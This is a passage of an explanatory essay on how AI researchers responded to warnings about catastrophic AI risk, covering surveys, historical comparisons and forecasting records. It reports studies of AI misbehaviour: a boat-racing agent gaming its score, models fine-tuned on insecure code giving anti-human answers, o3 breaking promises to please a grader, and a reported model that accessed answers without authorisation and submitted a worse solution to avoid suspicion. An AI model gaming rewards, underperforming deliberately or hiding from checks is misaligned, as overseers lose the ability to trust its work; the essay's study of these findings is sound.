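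Karnofsky's account is useful because few sceptics have described a change of mind in such detail, but it covers only one person. He also says that he had come to trust the effective altruism community, which had introduced him to the idea, and that MIRI had improved. By 2016, his organisation planned to make AI risk a major priority, according to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Experts' silence no longer counted as heavily against the warning, but researchers still had very little they could test.

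### What researchers said they wanted

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. About three-quarters said that humanity would eventually build very general AI. Of those, only 32% thought it might come within 50 years, and many gave ranges of 50 to 200 years or longer. Those who thought it would never happen most often said that they couldn't see it emerging from current progress.

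Gates then presented the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Fifty-five people accepted it at some point in the conversation and 40 never did. Some of the objectors expected normal development to solve the problem, or thought testing would catch bad behaviour before release. Others pointed out that people have conflicting goals too, or that an AI need not be perfectly aligned to be safe. Seventeen people said they worried more about misuse of AI. Some of those who did not want to work on the problem said they would first need to see examples of it in existing systems.

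Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, and people were reporting to the interviewer's own project. Gates also says the response rate was very low, which skewed the sample towards friendly people. The figures for the whole field would probably have been lower.

Those conversations did not show which written arguments work, so Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot study in which 28 randomly selected conference authors read or watched introductory material on AI safety. They rated most of it from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The favourite was *More Is Different for AI* by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman, a researcher on language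 models. Pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which readers in the effective altruism community admired, did worst. Respondents said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and asked for arguments that were "realistic" and not "speculative".

The study is limited evidence that technical people should do the warning. A commenter pointed out that its questions measured how agreeable a text was, not whether it persuaded anyone to take the risk seriously, so an article that never mentioned AI risk could have won. Steinhardt's series mostly argues that AI systems gain unexpected abilities as they grow, and the study used only its introduction and first three posts, which say little about catastrophe. Gates's talk is a better test because it was about the risk itself. It came second although Gates was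 not an AI researcher, possibly because it reported what researchers thought.

The pilot also cannot show whether readers were responding to the author's identity or to the writing, because the machine learning researchers wrote in a more technical style. A study that gave the same article to different readers under different names would show how much the name matters. With only 28 readers and no such comparison, the results are better evidence of what researchers like to read than of what changes their minds.

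### Does unfamiliarity explain the scepticism?

If experts ignored the warnings because they had never properly encountered the arguments, teaching them the arguments should help. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience or publications in AI. Two-thirds were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers. Among the main reasons to expect a conflict between AI and people is "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to preserve itself and gain resources. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well.

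People who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The gap was larger on another question, where 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the rest.

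Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety than from disagreement. But causation could equally run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The few safety researchers in the sample must also account for some of the correlation between familiarity and concern, since they knew the terms and were far more concerned than anyone else.

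Field's own experiment is a more direct test. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings by Russell, computer scientist Bill Joy and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention catastrophe. Russell's was the best received, but none of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. A reading of less than five minutes is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Even so, it does not support the hope that a short explanation would win experts over.

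Most respondents were not dismissive, as 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that these risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Many respondents (42%) thought advanced AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. One said that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another complained that the reading contained "no evidence".

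Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and those interested in AI safety were probably the most willing to reply. Actual concern may therefore have been lower than the survey found, and familiarity even lower. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety. Repeated surveys of AI researchers reached far more people but did not ask about these concepts.

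### Four warnings compared

After a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, Grace chose six features that seemed to make efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe unlikely to succeed. She then compared AI in 2015 with recombinant DNA on those features. MIRI, which was itself warning about AI, published the study, but the findings are not favorable to the warners. The ozone and pandemic columns below cover the same six features in the history of those warnings and are not from Grace's study.

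| Feature | AI in 2015 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Ozone, 1974–87 | Pandemics, before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | High: rule by machines has no precedent | Moderate: new organisms, but familiar kinds of harm | High: invisible damage to the whole atmosphere | Low: 1918 and SARS |
| Low scientific concern | Largely yes: AI researchers rarely led the effort | No: leading biologists raised the alarm | At first: few public allies, but specialists tested the idea | No |
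| Complex prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes, but researchers could measure each reaction | No for the general warning; yes for a particular virus |
| Response useful only against this risk | Partly | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Mostly | Partly: health systems have many other uses |
| Weak feedback | Yes | Yes at first | No: measurements kept correcting the models | Partly: small outbreaks and exercises exposed gaps |
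| Action 15 or more years ahead | Yes | No: the experiments were imminent | Yes for the largest predicted losses | No fixed date |

Biologists stopped work within months, while AI researchers did not. The largest difference Grace found between the two cases was how far off the dangers were. The biologists at Asilomar were dealing with experiments they could already do, and David Baltimore recalled that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away. Most efforts on AI concerned dangers at least 15 years off. Complexity does not explain the different responses, because Grace found that arguments about both risks relied on speculative reasoning across several disciplines, often by people who were not experts in them.

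Timing matters, but the ozone case suggests that it was not decisive. Molina and Rowland also predicted that the worst damage would come decades later, yet other chemists took up their hypothesis within a year because they could measure the reactions. The most important differences were probably whether leading scientists in the field shared the concern and whether researchers could test it. Biologists heard the warning from leaders of their own field and atmospheric chemists could test theirs, while AI researchers mostly heard from outsiders and had no experiment to run. Gates's respondents asked for both the scientific concern and the feedback that were missing. More leading researchers might have joined the warning if there had been something to measure. Four cases chosen for their fame cannot settle the matter, and the pandemic column shows that expert support does not guarantee action.

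The warning about AI was also easier to discount because it had no clear remedy. Even a researcher who accepted it in 2015 had no obvious experiment to stop. Selman pointed out that physical containment dealt with much of the hazard from recombinant DNA. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but the technologies behind them, such as face recognition, were already in ordinary use.

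AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looked for earlier efforts that shared all six features. The best match was Leo Szilard, a physicist who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret in 1936. Most other scientists took no interest for at least five years, partly because nobody had yet discovered fission. The first atomic bombs fell in 1945. Szilard's case shows that experts can ignore a speculative warning that is correct. But all four of AI Impacts' examples concern nuclear weapons, which turned out to be real, so the list, like Clarke's search for ignored experts, can't show how many similar warnings were wrong.

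### Borrowing Asilomar

AI researchers themselves made the comparison with recombinant DNA. The 2009 panel met at Asilomar, where biologists had debated their moratorium in 1975. Horvitz and Selman chose the site mainly as a pleasant place to think, but also for its association with responsible science. They added that "the symbolism stops there", because AI was progressing gradually and had no moratorium. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Tallinn, held an invitation-only conference at the same site and produced 23 Asilomar AI Principles.

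Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the Future of Life Institute used the prestige of the 1975 Asilomar meeting to legitimize its concern with the distant future. They say this drew attention away from harms that researchers had already documented, such as surveillance and racial bias, and from the companies that profit from the systems responsible. Prominent critics of those companies, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent from the institute's 2017 meeting. Blue and Hogan also contrast the wealthy people and technology institutions behind that meeting with the publicly funded scientists who led the 1975 one. Paul Berg, one of those scientists, had written in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is "simply too late" for his approach.

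The criticism about prestige is fair. The biologists were credible in 1975 partly because they had already stopped experiments they wanted to do. Hiring a conference centre is weaker evidence of a danger, because it costs the same whether or not the danger is real. The Future of Life Institute did not call for a pause in AI development until March 2023. But either side could use the prestige, and the 2009 panel had used the same setting to reassure the public.

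The criticism about present harms is about priorities, because racial bias in today's systems has no bearing on whether future systems could escape control. Blue and Hogan do not measure whether concern about one problem reduces action on the other. Their objection to a small group of experts setting the agenda is stronger, and it also applies to the original meeting in 1975. According to Grace, the organisers deliberately excluded the genetic engineering of people and the military uses of the technology.

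## Do technical demonstrations change AI researchers' minds?

Some of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 said they would need to see the problem in an existing system before they worked on it. Experimenters have since produced many demonstrations, of two quite different types.

A demonstration of capability shows that a system can do something powerful, such as finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software. A demonstration of danger shows a system pursuing an aim that nobody wanted it to have. The warning that people could lose control of AI depends on both. Yudkowsky worried about highly capable systems that don't reliably do what their users intend, and a system with bad aims would do little harm if it couldn't plan beyond the next sentence.

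### When is a demonstration strong evidence?

A demonstration supports a warning only if it could have failed. Suppose a test would turn up bad behaviour 60% of the time if the warning is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which should raise a sceptic's confidence in the warning from 5% to 24%. But if the experimenters ran 20 independent tests of this kind and published one that worked, they had an 88% chance of getting at least one positive result even if the warning was wrong. The ratio then falls to about 1.1, and the sceptic's confidence should hardly change.

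Outsiders rarely know how many tests found no effect, so it helps a great deal if other people can repeat the work. Repetition can show that an effect is real, but showing that it matters outside the laboratory requires a test that resembles the way people train and use AI. If an experimenter tells a model to pursue a goal by any means necessary and it does, the result mainly shows that the model follows instructions.

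### The boat that never finished

In the best-known early example, from December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

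Anyone with the game could check this, and nobody had told the agent to cheat. But it was weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. Programmers already knew that software exploits loopholes in whatever it is told to maximise, so they would have expected a result like this whether or not advanced AI was dangerous. The designers could also see the problem by watching the screen, and the obvious fix was a better scoring rule.

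Later experiments made that remedy look less adequate. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The reward was correct, but the agent learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was, and failed when the coin was somewhere else.

### Bad code and bad advice

Language models made possible experiments more obviously relevant to the warning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time, and some of these said that AI should enslave people. The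 original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is a fairer guide to how common the effect was.

In the experiment's comparisons, a model trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did one trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the examples was quietly harming someone.

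Before the paper came out, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Owain Evans, who led the team, the researchers found the real results highly surprising. The survey was informal, but it is a rare record of what experts expected before they knew the results. Other groups, including one at OpenAI, soon reproduced the effect. In January 2026, *Nature* published a version of the work reporting that some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

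The result surprised everyone, and it counts against confident reassurances that training will produce the intended behaviour. Developers who give such reassurances are relying on an understanding of training, and an experiment with 6,000 examples of bad code exposed a large gap in that understanding. The result does not vindicate the people who had warned about AI, because their theory had not predicted it either. The experiment was also still a long way from the harm they feared, since the model wrote alarming sentences but had no plan and took no action.

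### The broken promise

The 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research (a company that tests AI for deception) and OpenAI, addressed a more specific fear. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. The fear is that a model might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, rather than what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so researchers can't tell them apart by observing their behavior.

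The team separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what the model believed. They wrote two sets of false documents and trained one copy of the model on each. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the second, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

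Researchers ran this test on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run, which aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded completion and 24% when it supposedly rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. In both cases, the late version mostly did what the grader supposedly rewarded rather than what its developers wanted.

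The grader's supposed preferences also became more influential over the training run in 14 coding tests, where the documents concerned trivial style choices such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the results stayed flat or changed much less. This comparison makes it less likely that longer training simply made the model more responsive to anything it had read.

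The study could easily have failed, since the o3 run was not designed to produce this behaviour and the two lines might have stayed together. Outsiders can repeat the work only on other models, because only OpenAI has the intermediate versions of o3. The team ran part of the study on gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. A version that somebody else had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

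The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, and it became honest when it learned that honesty was rewarded. An optimist could conclude that developers should simply build graders that reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues reply that nothing would then keep the model honest when it isn't graded or when the grader makes mistakes, and that a model of this type would do well on alignment tests. Their reply is persuasive, but the experiment did not test the model without a grader. It also does not show how o3 behaved after safety training, which is the form people used.

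### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Many people who study AI think experiments like these are contrived, or that researchers read too much into them. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argued this at length in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and admirers concluded she had invented a word. Herbert Terrace later hoped to confirm such findings with his own chimpanzee, but when he studied the video recordings, he found that much of the signing copied or responded to the trainers.

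Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in the study of scheming: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, weak theory, and descriptions of software in terms of human wants and beliefs. They also objected to tests whose instructions push a model towards the behaviour the experimenters then report. They argued that the evidence for scheming had to meet ordinary scientific standards, not that scheming was impossible.

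Some experiments are contrived for a good reason. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic argued for deliberately building "model organisms" of misalignment, much as biologists breed mice with a disease to study it. This is a sound way to learn how misalignment works and what might fix it, but it doesn't show how common misalignment is in models that weren't built to have it, which is mostly what sceptics about AI risk want to know.

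Good controls answer sceptics better than a striking transcript does. Betley's group and Højmark's group both compared models that differed in one respect, so neither relied on such a transcript. Højmark and colleagues also defined reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change, which avoids arguments about what the model really wants. They trained the false beliefs into the models because models often recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code the user preferred.

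Some evidence also comes from training that was not designed to test for scheming. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is hard to dismiss as contrived, but it is an anecdote, and Højmark and colleagues say they cherry-picked their own published transcripts. Summerfield's warning applies fully to such anecdotes but much less to the controlled results, though it remains uncertain how much follows from those results. Unlike the 1987 flights into the ozone hole, none of these experiments detected the feared harm in progress.

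### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

The two most famous changes of mind came before the language model experiments described here. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so he could talk freely about the risks. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

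Geoffrey Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he changed his mind because of what the systems could do. He estimated that GPT-4 had at most about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain, yet he said it knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He inferred that these systems might have a better way of learning than the brain does. He also said that whatever one copy of a system learned could be shared with every other copy at once, which people can't do.

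Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that he and others now thought it could come within a few years or decades. By his own account, he had known the arguments about misaligned goals for some time, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 made them urgent to him.

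Both men already had an argument that very capable AI could be hard to control, but they had set it aside because such AI seemed remote. A demonstration of capability was enough to make them reconsider it, and neither gave a demonstration of danger as his main reason. The same demonstration may not persuade someone who rejects the argument itself. LeCun had seen the same systems and remained unconvinced, partly because he thought language models lacked the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that a dangerous system would need.

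Hinton and Bengio have kept to their new position. Both co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), as did Eric Horvitz, who set up the sceptical 2009 panel. The title is a hypothetical question, so it does not commit any of them to expecting an intelligence explosion.

### What the surveys show

Three people are too few to represent a field of tens of thousands. AI Impacts has the longest record of what ordinary AI researchers think, having asked authors at leading conferences nearly identical questions since 2016. The dates below are those by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

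| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of machines outdoing people at every task | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the second and third surveys. The forecast moved by 13 years in that one-year interval, after moving by one year in the previous six. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that inviting authors from more conferences made no notable difference, so a change in who answered probably doesn't explain the shift. A demonstration of capability seems to have changed many researchers' minds, as it did Hinton's. But across 32 specific tasks, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

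The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, did not change. Researchers therefore appear to have come to expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous. These beliefs are consistent unless the safety of AI depends on having time to prepare.

But a median is a poor way to detect such changes, because people tend to answer in round numbers and many choose 5%. Suppose 45% of researchers answer below 5% and another 15% answer exactly 5%. Nearly one researcher in ten could then move from below 5% to above it without changing the median. The mean can also differ greatly from the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that one question in the 2023 survey, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority of respondents must have given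 very high figures.

Between 38% and 51% of the researchers surveyed in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Still, about 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take a survey in 2023. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Asking for the probability of extinction implies that extinction is a serious possibility, so a polite respondent may write a small number instead of zero.

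AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. It adds that half of the respondents answered a question about everyday harms such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction, and that people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else.

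These replies answer the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but they are less effective against Dietterich's objection to the questions. If the wording suggests 5%, it should most easily sway people who have never considered the matter, so their agreement with everyone else is weak evidence against his objection. The same survey shows how much wording can matter. When Grace and colleagues asked about every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the forecast date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. Respondents asked to name a year put machines that outperform people at every task 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put them 34 years away.

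In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London (UCL) avoided the problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% put existential risk first. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the sample thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the opposite.

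Both sets of results can be true. A person may put the chance of extinction at 5%, which is very high for such an outcome, and still worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. Differences in who responded may also matter. According to AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, 4% of the researchers UCL contacted replied, compared with 15% for its own survey. Dietterich's objection weakens the 5% figure as a measure of how likely disaster is more than it weakens comparisons over time, because the wording hardly changed between surveys and any bias it caused should have been much the same in each.

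### After the danger experiments

The table ends too early to show how demonstrations of danger have affected researchers' views. Of the three described above, only the boat race came before the 2023 survey. AI Impacts has since released its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that expected dates moved earlier again, but those researchers also answered before the results on insecure code came out.

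More recent evidence suggests that concern has grown, at least among people close to the most advanced systems. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, although academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff. The interviewers sought people who worked at frontier companies or had published on self-improving AI, so the sample does not represent the whole field.

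Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. It warned of a "real risk" that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Several signatories published comments explaining why they signed, and the speed of progress was a common reason. One cited CyberGym and ExploitGym, tests in which AI agents find and exploit real weaknesses in software. This comment is direct testimony that a demonstration of capability mattered to a signatory.

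In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The new question is about policy, whereas the steady 5% is an estimate of the chance of extinction, so the result doesn't show that the experiments of 2025 and 2026 changed researchers' minds about the risk. Someone who has put that chance at 5% since 2016 could have favoured a slowdown all along, and someone who thinks extinction impossible might favour one to protect jobs.

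Other developments also make it hard to attribute researchers' changes of position to technical demonstrations. In September, Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* attributed the sudden alarm to a series of incidents and stark warnings from researchers. AI had also become far more capable. A researcher who changed position in 2026 might have been responding to any of these, or to colleagues who had changed position first.

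The best available evidence therefore links demonstrations of capability to earlier expected dates, but does not measure the effect of demonstrations of danger. Field's randomised experiment tested only warnings that argued in words, but the same design could measure this effect. It could give one group of researchers the o3 results, another a capability result from the same month and a third an unrelated paper, and then ask all of them the extinction question that AI Impacts has used for years. With a few hundred people in each group, the experiment could detect quite modest effects if it reported the whole distribution of answers and not just the median.

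## How much credibility does a correct forecast earn?

Unlike a technical demonstration, which is evidence about AI, a correct forecast is evidence about the forecaster. Goldman lists track records among the evidence that people can use when they can't judge an argument themselves, and a dated prediction is also a costly signal. By late 2026, some of the people who warned about AI had good forecasting records. But they had predicted what AI would be able to do, and nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes.

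### How to score a forecast

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and a rival gives it 2%. If the event happens, a listener who used to trust the two equally should now give the first forecaster ten times as much weight as the rival, because the first thought the event ten times as likely. If it doesn't happen, the listener should favour the rival by only about 1.2 to 1, because the rival gave that outcome a 98% chance and the first forecaster gave it 80%.

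A forecaster who gives 20% to every frightening possibility loses a little credibility each time one fails to happen. These losses compound, and about eleven of them cancel the credibility gained from one success. A listener therefore needs to see all of a forecaster's predictions, including the ones the forecaster no longer mentions.

Only a forecast that could have failed earns any credit. Ralph Baric's warning that the question was "when", not "if", gave no date, so it earned none. A prediction that AI will "transform medicine" is too vague to check, because a friendly judge could call almost any outcome a success. The event also has to be surprising. If a forecaster gave an event a 95% chance and rivals gave it 90%, its occurrence favors the forecaster by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.06.

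Even a dated, specific and surprising forecast may come true by luck. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right, and that perfect record is no evidence of skill. The best record in any large group is also partly luck, so it overstates the winner's skill. Scoring the winner again on new questions corrects for this.

The best-known forecasting records belong to superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in tournaments that score predictions about world events. The research behind these tournaments goes back to the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what made them experts (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that superforecasters are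 the top 1.5% of a self-selecting group, and that tournament questions are much tidier than most real problems.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded participants for accurate predictions and for explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups argued again and submitted new forecasts.

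In a forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki. The two groups debated for months, with a reward for being persuasive, but hardly moved closer together. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis of whether faster science is worth its dangers, still treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological disasters, though it warns that they may be wrong.

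By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Four of them were about tests of AI, and AI did better on all four than either group had expected. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
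| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so together they provide evidence much closer to that of a single result.

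On questions in their own fields, the experts were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and on green technology they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year; the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Experts seem to expect faster progress in the technologies they study than superforecasters do, and this time their forecasts were closer on AI and further off on climate. Some of their success on AI may therefore reflect enthusiasm rather than insight.

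Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended current trends. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so a forecaster could do well by expecting little to happen. That habit is less useful for judging a warning about something unprecedented.

### What would change their minds?

The institute wanted to know why the debate had changed so few minds, so it ran a smaller study in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100.

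The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said it was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so some of the decrease was not due to the sceptics' arguments.

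Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock. Such stubbornness isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics worry more, while years of progress without one would make the concerned group worry less. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the typical sceptic and the typical concerned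 participant, on average, only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

Otherwise, the two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The sceptics named lethal new technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned group named progress in alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. At least half of each group had a question that was roughly as informative as the ones in these examples. A sceptic who starts at 1% rises to 3.4% if an event happens and falls to 0.4% if it doesn't. A concerned participant who starts at 25% falls to 6.2% after one result and rises to 29.7% after the other. Even the evidence they most wanted would leave most participants on the side where they started.

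Neither progress in most AI capabilities nor AI's effects on the economy over the next few years would have changed many minds. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045 and the median sceptic in 2450. Their estimates of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

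### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about how AI might develop in each of the next five years. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded the story's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven correct out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. Collier (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, called the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

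The essay seems to have impressed OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that the company hired Kokotajlo for its policy team a year later, and implies that the essay was the reason. But OpenAI was hardly sceptical about AI progress, so the hire is weak evidence that a good record persuades sceptics.

A score of 19 out of 35 is hard to judge. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, and nobody else made forecasts on the same list, so there is no ratio to calculate. A grader who already knows what happened may also misjudge how surprising a prediction was in 2021. And other people may have written scenarios that year that nobody graded because they were obviously wrong.

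Kokotajlo's next scenario was therefore the fairer test of his skill. *AI 2027*, which he and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. At that rate, developments they had expected to take a year would take about 18 months. They later raised the estimate to 75%.

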